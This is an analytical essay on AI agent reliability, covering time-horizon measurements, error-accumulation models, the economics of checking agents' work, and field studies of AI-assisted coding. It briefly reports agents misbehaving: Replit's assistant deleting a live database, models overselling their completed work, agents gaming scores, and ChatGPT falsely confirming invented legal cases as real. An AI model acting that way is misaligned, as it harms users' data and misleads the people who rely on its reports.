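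On tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, an agent with a *k* below 1 is less reliable than one with the same horizon and a constant failure rate, so it is harder to leave unsupervised. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week, would be 80% reliable on tasks of 13 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of 35 minutes. With a *k* of 0.6, it would be 80% reliable on tasks of six hours and 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes.

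Nobody knows whether the two-minute figure is right. METR uses a third curve, and Hamilton found that it and the Weibull curve fitted the data about equally well, each fitting better for seven language models. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as on METR's. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Much of the work people want to hand over needs at least 99% reliability, so the data are most limited at the success rates that matter most to premise 4.

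### Why the rate might fall

Hamilton takes the falling rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, instead of accumulating errors. But METR's data record only whether an agent completed each task, not when it failed. The falling rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, which can be misleading.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. The agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it completes 81% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, or 45% overall, whereas a constant failure rate would predict 36%. Its hourly failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though the rate is constant within each kind of task and the agent never repairs its errors. Ord warned about this effect in his first essay,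 before Hamilton's analysis.

Other figures from METR suggest that tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, only about 3% of these tasks would have gone the same way all six times, rather than about two thirds.

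Near its horizon, then, GPT-5 was more like the agent that always fails the same ten tasks in 100 than the one that fails at random. A better explanation than accumulating slips is that longer tasks are more likely to require something the agent can't do. Suppose each hour of work has a 20% chance of including an obstacle the agent can't get past, such as a badly documented file format. The agent can then do 80% of one-hour tasks, 64% of two-hour tasks and 11% of ten-hour tasks. Success falls with task length exactly as *p*ⁿ does, but the failures aren't random, because the agent fails the same tasks however often it tries them.

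Retrying helps only if random slips cause the failures. If missing skills cause them, a model that acquires one of those skills will immediately be able to do a whole class of long tasks. METR's split into thirds suggests that both happen, so we can't tell from average success rates alone how much of premise 2 is about accumulating errors.

Task length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, an agent that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of half-hour tasks, so this result is strong evidence against a constant failure rate. Fithian concludes that going from a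 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked, but this does not apply to the growth since models passed 30 minutes.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Independence can also fail because one error makes later errors more likely. Fan and colleagues found that confabulation increased in later turns of a conversation because models built on their earlier errors, and the vending agents went from misreading a delivery date to reporting cybercrime. This snowballing makes recovery less likely, and recovery is the main reason to expect agents to do better than *p*ⁿ. It doesn't make *p*ⁿ too optimistic, because in that formula the first error is already fatal.

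The evidence on whether agents recover from their mistakes is mixed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites research in which models that reviewed their own reasoning did not reliably improve it without outside information. Both can be true because some tasks provide that information and others don't. A programmer's agent gets an error message when its code doesn't run, which helps it find the mistake, while an agent writing a market analysis gets no such message. METR's tasks all have results that a program can check, so they are probably among the tasks where recovery is easier.

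In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened the same kinds of task to study how agents fail. They measured length by the fewest actions needed to complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 online takes eight, for example. By this measure, an agent that takes 50 actions over a simple job is failing at a short task rather than attempting a long one. They lengthened some tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as extra permission checks on a computer, and others by joining several tasks into one.

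Researchers collected more than 3,100 attempts by agents running on versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, both since replaced, at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model then sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories. As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors came to dominate. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it finished copying the data. In a typical memory failure, the agent loses track of a condition it was given at the start.

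One of their examples fits *p*ⁿ badly. A simulated robot may reliably move a single coloured cube yet fail completely when a task needs three steps in sequence. If it managed single moves 95% of the time, it should manage three in a row 86% of the time. To succeed at three only once in 20 attempts, it would have to get each move right just 37% of the time. Something other than accumulated slips must be stopping it, most likely the need for a plan, which a single move doesn't require. Web agents handled similar numbers of steps without trouble, so agents don't all fail at the same number of steps.

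The sorting is somewhat subjective. On 40 sample attempts, agreement between human experts was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the model's agreement with the human labels was higher, at 0.84. Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models alone won't be enough and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and control. Their results show that planning and memory are the weak points of these models on longer tasks, but not that the next generation will share them, which would take a comparison across generations.

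Chen and colleagues argue that the software around a model often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model itself does. They list whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as one of the field's most important open questions. Their first literature search found only ten papers on the subject's theory, limits and safety. Anyone who uses *p*ⁿ to predict what future agents will be unable to do is relying on an unestablished theory.

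### From hours to a working week

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate a 50% horizon accurately, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails and many that it completes. When an agent completes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks, and METR has to use experts' guesses where it has no reliable times for humans to complete a task.

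*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update with much longer tasks that METR released in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, states that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

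That growth is the best evidence against the strong form of premise 2, which says that long tasks fail because they are long. Two-hour tasks were near the limit for the best models of 2025 but are well within the limit for the best models now. The weaker form still holds, because at any given time agents usually fail at tasks beyond a certain length, and they succeed occasionally at tasks of a given length before they succeed reliably.

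Ord's ratios can be used to estimate roughly how far the 80% and 99% horizons lag behind the 50% horizon. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, and if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will reach any given length six to ten months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon will reach it between 22 months and about three years after. The shorter delays assume a constant failure rate and the longer ones a *k* of 0.6. If the 50% horizon has just reached a working week, the 99% horizon might reach it by the end of 2029, but only on tasks like METR's, and only if the trend continues for three more years, which is not guaranteed.

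Work outside METR's collection is harder for agents. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on those. When models were asked to design new AI tests for METR, they produced none that its researchers considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

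OpenAI's figures for its own research are also lower. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A 50% horizon of a few hours, meaning that agents succeed on half of tasks that long, is less than a tenth of a working week.

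Part of the gap may exist because the two organisations measure time differently. METR's testers are new to each task, so they need longer than an insider would. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a three-hour task by its count is bigger than a three-hour task by METR's. METR has also found that agents' scores drop substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI's agents work on messy tasks, where a result that passes the tests may still be unusable.

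The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than the famous charts do, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the horizon on OpenAI's own work, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

He is right about the level, but the trend is less clear. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend predicts almost a fourfold increase, which these figures are too coarse to rule out. Naam's result may differ because he compares different months or because he uses a higher success rate, since agents can get better at hard tasks without becoming dependable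 on easy ones.

In OpenAI's data, success also fell less on longer tasks than it would have if failures came at a constant rate. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean 21% on the longer ones. The actual figure was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. Researchers may have chosen easier kinds of work when they gave agents long tasks, which would make the drop smaller.

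The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length, so task type is a better guide for managers at OpenAI deciding what to delegate. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Success rates varied by 54 percentage points across these kinds of work, compared with 11 between the shorter and longer tasks.

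### An obstacle or the last obstacle

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that building superhuman AI would probably lead to human extinction, agree with critics that making things up limits what models can do. In *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of designing a moon rocket, which takes long chains of reasoning with very few errors. A system that invents facts, and doesn't always notice or care, will struggle with such work.

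They conclude that unreliability could hold AI back for years, or that reliability could be the last missing piece, so that a single clever idea would carry AI past some critical threshold. They don't claim to know which. A solution would be very profitable and many people are looking for one, so somebody may soon find it, but the search has already lasted several years, so the problem may be unusually hard. Either way, they expect more reliable systems eventually, whether from adjusted language models or from a new design.

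The way errors accumulate supports the second possibility as much as the first. If an error rate of 1% per step ruins long tasks, cutting it to 0.1% should let agents complete tasks ten times as long. The gain is larger if the failure rate falls as a task goes on. With a *k* of 0.6, cutting the rate to a tenth at every point makes every horizon about 46 times as long.

Even jumps of that size would be less of a break with the past than they sound, since METR's trend, at one doubling every 3.6 months, produces a tenfold gain in a year and a 46-fold gain in about 20 months. It would be more surprising if an agent recovered from trouble as well as people seem to. With the human *k* of 0.37, such an agent would complete 22% of tasks eight times as long as its horizon, rather than 9%. Hamilton found no link between *k* and model size. His estimates are noisy, but if that result holds up, better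 recovery will have to come from something other than scale.

Greater reliability would also do little where agents fail because they lack a skill. The models that designed tests for METR produced nothing its researchers could use, and fewer mistakes would have helped only if mistakes were what made the designs unusable. The models may instead lack the judgment such work requires, which is harder to train because no program can grade it.

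## When unreliable work is still worth having

Agents could keep making mistakes, and fail most very long tasks, and still be useful. The argument that they would be useless also needs premise 3, that finding the errors takes about as much effort as doing the work, and premise 4, that work is useless if people can neither trust it nor easily check it. Simple arithmetic shows when each premise holds.

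### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent gets a piece of work right with probability *p*, and correct work is worth *V*. A mistake that nobody catches costs *L*. On average, unchecked work is worth

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Now suppose someone checks the work, at a cost of *k*, and catches a share *d* of the mistakes. If they throw the faulty work away, so that it brings neither gain nor loss, the average value is

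*pV* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *k*

The table applies these formulas to an agent that is right 90% of the time, on work worth 100, with a check that catches 95% of mistakes.

| Cost of an uncaught mistake | No check | Check costing 10 | Check costing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | ≈80 | ≈−10 |
| 2,000 | −110 | 70 | −20 |
| 20,000 | −1,910 | −20 | −110 |

The agent is equally unreliable in every row. If a mistake costs only 50, perhaps because a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes, skipping the check is best. Premise 4 fails here, because the work is valuable even though nobody trusts or checks it. If a mistake costs 2,000, unchecked work does more harm than good, and it is worth having only with the cheap check. At 20,000, even the cheap check isn't enough, because the one mistake in 20 that it misses does too much damage.

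A check is worth making if the average harm it prevents, (1 − *p*)*dL*, is greater than its cost. A check that costs 10 is not worth making when a mistake costs 50, because it prevents only 4.75 in harm on average, but it is worth making when a mistake costs 2,000, because it then prevents 190.

Accuracy matters too. If the agent were right 99% of the time, unchecked work in the middle row would be worth 79 instead of −110. Users usually can't make a model more accurate, but they can often make its mistakes less harmful, for instance by letting it work on a copy of a database. They can also check less of the work if the agent tends to be less sure when it is wrong. Suppose all its mistakes fall in the fifth of the work it is least sure about. Checking only that fifth, at 100 apiece, costs an average of 20 per piece of work, which raises the value in the middle row from −20 to 60.

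Even if the agent's work has positive value, a firm should use a person instead if that would leave a larger gain. Suppose a person never makes a mistake and charges 60, leaving a gain of 40. In the middle row, the agent with the cheap check is better, at 70. But if checking also costs 60, as it would under premise 3, the agent's work is worth only 20, and the firm should use the person. Premise 3 therefore greatly weakens the case for the agent even where its work keeps some value. The formulas also omit the agent's running costs and any good work that the check wrongly rejects, both of which would lower the agent's value.

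### The robot that wrecks the factory

Checking can't help if a mistake does its damage immediately. A forum commenter on *Why I take short timelines seriously*, an essay about how soon AGI might arrive, imagines a robot that assembles gears for other robots but wrecks itself and the equipment around it one time in a hundred. If each accident costs more than 99 successful assemblies are worth, the robot isn't worth using.

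This example is the best case for the argument because a cleverer robot would not help. It might make slightly better gears, but a set of gears has limited value. Inspecting the finished gears wouldn't help either, since *d* includes only the mistakes that someone catches before they do harm. Software agents can fail in the same way, as Replit's assistant did when it deleted a live database.

Rearranging the first formula gives the reliability that an unchecked agent needs to be worth using:

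*p* > *L* / (*L* + *V*)

If a failure costs 99 times what a success is worth, the agent must be right more than 99% of the time to be worth using. Another participant in the discussion fears that AI will get stuck at 99% reliability when productive work requires 99.9999%. By this formula, work requires 99.9999% only if a failure costs about a million times what a success is worth. Driving may qualify, since a one-mile trip is worth perhaps a dollar and a fatal crash costs millions, but few office tasks come close.

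One proposal in the same discussion is to use unreliable AGI where its failures would do little harm, such as in mines without people or in shops after closing time. The proposal's estimate that 25% to 50% of the world economy could be automated this way comes with no calculation. The principle is sound, because keeping people away from a robot reduces *L* without requiring a better robot. But this wouldn't make the gear robot worth using, because it damages the machines it has to work beside.

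Strange failures can also make supervision harder. One participant would hesitate to employ an AI software engineer that was great 99% of the time but failed inexplicably the other 1%, because it would be stressful to supervise. A supervisor who doesn't know what kind of mistake to expect has to check everything, which raises *k*, and will still miss more, which lowers *d*. So Premise 3 can be true even of an agent that makes few mistakes.

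### Why some work is cheap to check

A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a minute by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Finding a mathematical proof can take years of false starts, but a reader only has to follow the steps that worked, and a program can do this if the proof is in a formal language. A computer can check code in seconds if it comes with good tests. In all these cases, someone has set out in advance what counts as correct, and the checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer.

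Tests catch only the problems they check for. When Ryan Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program, the old tests passed because they were still testing the old code. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AIs completed easily checked software engineering work that would take people months or years. That is far longer than the working week that METR's tasks suggest, so the length of a job may matter less than how easily an agent can check its results.

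Legal advice is much harder to check. Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists, but whether the advice is sound depends on how a court would see the client's situation, and most advice never reaches a court. It may take years to learn whether a research question was worth pursuing. A company that follows one strategy never finds out how the alternatives would have turned out, and luck affects the result of the one it chose. Checking such work means repeating much of the reasoning, which takes about as much expertise as doing it, so premise 3 is close to true here.

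*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), an analysis of how firms combine AI services, points out that a customer may be unable to tell whether expert work was correct even after using it. It adds that this problem should shrink where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it. That may be true of some legal and accounting work, but better tools won't show what would have happened if the customer had followed a different strategy.

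Fluent writing adds to the work of checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that AI produces plausible scientific work, but a checker has to establish that the work is reliable, which can't be judged from how it reads. Every reader who needs to rely on a paper has to check it again. If a check takes three hours and 20 readers each do their own, they spend 60 hours on a paper that an agent may have written in ten minutes. Publishing the results of one good check would save most of that time.

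Easy checking also doesn't remove all the human effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates how new a task is from how easily a program can check it. An agent can fix routine bugs almost alone, but a person has to review a standard report. An agent writing a new algorithm can correct itself if it has a good set of tests, but a person still has to decide what the algorithm should do. Frontier research and product strategy have unclear goals and results that are hard to check, so they need people at both the start and the end.

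### Verification as the limit on what AGI is worth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that when machines can do almost any task cheaply, growth will depend on how much of their work people can verify. For each task, they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of checking it. More computing power and knowledge reduce the first cost. The second is

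cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes for a mistake to come to light, which may be milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. The formula counts the delay as a cost because somebody is responsible for the outcome in the meantime, even if reading the work took only an hour. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can foresee problems without waiting for them. But experts charge more, and one with twice the experience who charges three times as much costs 50% more overall.

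A task is worth automating if a machine can do it for less than a person's wage, and worth verifying if the check costs less than a set budget. Tasks therefore fall into four zones, depending on whether they are worth automating, verifying, both or neither.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

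More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but it doesn't make them cheaper to verify. Moving them from right to left requires measures such as better records of what agents do, simulated practice for the people who check their work, or liability rules that make firms willing to spend more on checks. Catalini and colleagues think corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital will end up in the runaway risk zone, where agents' work looks successful for years before its faults appear.

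People may even become less able to check agents' work. They become experts partly by doing routine work, which agents take over first. In the simplest version of the model, long-run experience is proportional to the time people spend on such work and on deliberate practice. If that time halves, experience eventually halves too, and every check takes twice as long.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the paper fun and full of ideas in issue 447 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, but wondered whether it was "theory slop". He thought parts of it read like AI-generated text and that the economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument, though he said there was no way to know. A review called *Theory Slop*, written partly with Claude, complains that Catalini and colleagues thank four AI models for their help but apparently had none of them check whether the citations supported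 the claims. In the same acknowledgement, they say they did the verification themselves.

The more serious problem is that the model assumes premise 4, because its equation for output counts only verified agent work. In the model, unchecked work adds nothing, and it wastes resources and leaves hidden faults to the extent that the agents' aims have drifted from what people intended. Yet in the example where a mistake cost 50, unchecked work was worth 85, more than the same work with a check. A sensible user would pay at most 4.75 for the check, which costs 10, and so would skip it. Catalini and colleagues would therefore put this harmless work in the runaway risk zone.

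Their equations also don't show that verification caps output. If people can verify 30% of tasks, ten times as many agents will produce ten times as much verified work. Verified output would level off only if that share fell as the number of agents grew, either because experience declined or because people ran out of time to check. The equations include the decline in experience, but in them the amount of work to check doesn't affect the share. Catalini and colleagues discuss the shortage of expert time in words and leave modelling it formally to a later version.

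Their warning is stronger when the people who decide whether to check don't bear the cost of mistakes. Suppose a mistake costs 2,000 but only 50 of that falls on the firm using the agent. Unchecked work is then worth 85 to the firm and checked work about 80, so the firm gains by skipping the check. For society as a whole, though, unchecked work is worth −110 and checked work 70. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, the firm would want the check too.

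*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a model of a single worker to show that the same conflict can arise inside an organisation. In one example, the AI gets a task right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so before counting effort, handing the task over unchecked leaves them an average of 1.4 worse off than doing it by hand. A worker who can do it by hand for 1.3 units of effort will do so. One who needs 1.5 will always hand it over, and won't check the result if they are poor at spotting errors. Handing it over unchecked leaves that worker 0.1 better off but the institution 2.15 worse off, because the institution has more at stake and puts less value on the effort saved.

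A tiny difference between two workers thus leads them to behave completely differently. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can leave the institution worse off, because some workers then delegate too much. Workers may therefore skip a check even when it would be worthwhile.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that decide both how much AI capacity to install and how much to spend on verifying its work. In the model, part of the problem is that firms install too much AI for the verification they pay for. Society would gain if they moved a little of their spending from capacity to verification. Useful output would stay about the same, and the agents would put less of their capacity into scoring well without doing what the firm needs. But for a given amount of capacity, firms don't necessarily buy too little verification, and if they face no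 common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would even benefit society.

### People make mistakes too

A common reply to critics of unreliable AI is that people are unreliable too, and employers pay them anyway. The comparison is fair if it includes the cost of mistakes and checks. Suppose a person is right 98% of the time and charges 60, and a mistake again costs 2,000. This person's work is worth −2 unchecked, and 26 with a colleague's check that costs 10 and catches 95% of mistakes. The agent makes five times as many mistakes, but its work is worth 70 with the same check because the agent costs so little to run.

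This result depends on the check working equally well for the agent and the person. If the colleague catches only 70% of the agent's mistakes, because the mistakes are unfamiliar or look convincing, the agent's work is worth 20 and the person is the better choice. Employers know roughly how people go wrong, and have long dealt with it by training staff, holding them responsible and getting second opinions on important decisions. Some of these methods work less well on many copies of one model.

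A human trainee usually learns from a mistake, whereas a model in use generally doesn't unless someone adds a note to its instructions or memory. But a developer who corrects a model can correct every copy at once, and tests of one copy apply to all the others, while every surgeon has to pass the exams separately. A bad update also reaches every copy. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful was in software that many users shared, so it wasn't confined to one user.

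Accountability carries over less well from people to AI. People are careful partly because they could lose their job or licence over a serious mistake, and a copy of a model has neither. The company that uses it can still be held responsible. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports that Christian Catalini expects companies that understand the risks and can underwrite them to profit most. Underwriting the risks would give these companies a reason to be careful and would compensate people for losses that money can repair. But insurance works best when accidents happen independently. A thousand bookkeepers are unlikely to misread a new tax rule in the same way, but a thousand copies of one model might, and the claims would all arrive together.

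Shared errors do the most damage to second opinions. Two people who err independently on 10% of cases each will both be wrong on only 1%, but two copies of a model that always fail on the same 10% will both be wrong on all of them, which makes the second opinion worthless. Murray reports Catalini's warning that, for this reason, using AI to check AI can create false confidence. The formal model by Catalini and colleagues includes a large penalty for shared errors, but they assume its size rather than measure it.

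METR's results for GPT-5 give a rough idea of how large the effect can be. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its limit and had mixed results on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, a second copy would succeed only about one time in six when the first had failed, compared with half the time if their errors were independent. If a check caught only one mistake in six, the agent's work in the earlier example would be worth about −87 instead of 70.

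Human experts aren't fully independent either. Catalini and colleagues illustrate the danger of moving faster than anyone can check with thalidomide and the complex securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash. Human experts produced both, and many others accepted them. Still, a hospital that wants a second opinion can ask a doctor who trained elsewhere, and a company can similarly have a different model or an ordinary program check its AI's work.

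Even a copy of the same model may catch a mistake in work it couldn't have done itself, as long as checking the work is much easier than doing it. For example, it can spot a repeated number in a sudoku it would have failed to solve. Checking legal advice or strategy requires repeating much of the reasoning, and a copy may well make the same mistake.

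## What use in practice has shown

Many companies already let unreliable agents do real work, and some keep good records of the results. Software companies keep the best records, because their systems log who wrote each change to the code, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. Productivity was measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which becomes part of the program once someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

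The developers could use AI coding tools as much as they liked, and eventually used mainly Claude Code. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models that Ryan Greenblatt found overselling their work, both came out during this period, but the company's logs don't record which models its developers used.

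The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier one fell slightly, when it should have risen if the agents had been filling the code with serious faults. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not inflating the number of pull requests by splitting up their work.

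AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, and much else changed at the company over the same months. To account for this, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted the tools, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

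The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. But $856 spread over 44 pull requests is about $19 each, probably less than the company pays for half an hour of an engineer's time. The company seems to have thought the AI was worth paying for even though it was unreliable.

### Less checking, no visible harm

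The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and approved another half or so without comment, as before.

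Because there were so many more pull requests, these shares don't show how the counts changed. The number that got a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds, so reviewers did more careful work in total, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company doubled its output without a matching increase in review or a visible increase in faults. That would not have been possible if finding the errors took about as much effort as writing the code, so the result is a problem for premise 3. Many of the reviews the company dropped may not have been worth doing, like the check in the earlier example that cost 10 and prevented 4.75 in harm. The AI reviewers may also have caught most of what people used to catch.

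A more worrying explanation is that the faults exist but nobody has found them. He and colleagues point out that counts of reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A developer who never read a change closely is also less likely to notice that it needs undoing. Reverts per developer did rise to about 1.4 times their earlier level, though output rose more. The data rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but a slow decline could take years to show.

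Other organisations have cut back less on human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Throughout the period covered, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who submit many pull requests rather than from a general habit of accepting AI code without review.

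None of this shows that agents could run a software company. An employee was responsible for each pull request, and other employees still looked at two thirds of them. The company was also about as favourable a place for AI as one could find, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The gains came mainly in code repositories created since 2022, where adoption raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimated increase was 12%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. But a general AI would have to work on many systems like the old ones, which are full of decisions that nobody wrote down.

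### From code to finished products

A merged pull request still has to be released before customers can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked further along the process, combining the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use. Autocomplete, the first of three generations of tool, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% once developers added interactive agents, which work alongside a programmer, and 180% once they also added autonomous agents, which work alone.

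The move to autonomous agents brought the smallest proportional gain, about 17%, from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original activity. One would expect this if agents lose much of their value when nobody supervises them, but the newest tools have also had the least time to show an effect.

The gains from AI shrank between the start of a software project and the public's use of the finished product. Developers who used AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than developers who didn't, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the research. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total app use.

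They explain the shrinkage by a weak link. Software needs both AI effort and human effort, and a lot of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs can't replace each other at all and grows as they become interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. To see what such a low number means, suppose that a release depends equally on *A*, the work that AI speeds up, and *H*, the work that people still do. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

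output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24, and even an infinite *A* would raise it only to 1.26. With *A* at 2.8, if people could also get through twice as much of their part, output would be about 2.3. The equal split is only an illustration, but it shows how a very large gain in coding can produce only a modest gain in releases.

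This result supports critics of AI only if the weak link is weak because agents are unreliable. Some of *H* is surely testing and review, and a more dependable agent would need less of both. But *H* also includes deciding what to build, agreeing on it with colleagues and finding customers, which even a flawless programmer would leave undone. No improvement in reliability would give people more hours to use apps, either.

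For the same reason, an elasticity estimated today is a poor guide to AGI. It reflects a division of labour in which people do the rest of the job, most of which a general AI could by definition do too. The weak link would disappear if people handed that work over, but if they kept it because they didn't trust the machine, the link would remain and the critics would be right about the cause.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?*, which analyses code by 160,000 GitHub developers, finds a far smaller effect. Using a classifier trained to recognise AI's style, it estimates that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this has raised the quarterly output of code by 3.6%. Experienced programmers got nearly all of the gain, and early-career programmers got no significant benefit. This may be because a fallible assistant is more useful to people who can spot its mistakes.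 But at the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers below the senior level gained 27% and senior engineers 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Engineers there reviewed one another's work, which may have partly made up for inexperience.

### Engineering without answers

In research, people may still have to do the work that matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

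The agents did all the engineering without human help and did it reliably for days at a stretch, which is more than most versions of premise 2 allow. But they made no substantial progress on either research question and produced nothing the experts could use as an answer. This looks more like a missing skill than an accumulation of small errors, and an agent that never confabulated might have failed in the same way.

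Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's approach harshly. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because the alternatives also have problems. Tests that a program can mark leave out open-ended research, and blind peer reviewers are overworked and inconsistent. The experiment also shows how much work premise 3 can involve. Only someone who had already worked on the question was well placed to judge whether the agent had answered it, and for most new research no such person exists.

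### Cheap checks that nobody made

Invented court cases are the best-known harm from confabulation, though they are easy to catch. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers could have discovered this in minutes with a legal database, but he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. The airline's lawyers searched for the cases and couldn't find them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000, and noted that such filings waste the time and money of the other side and the court.

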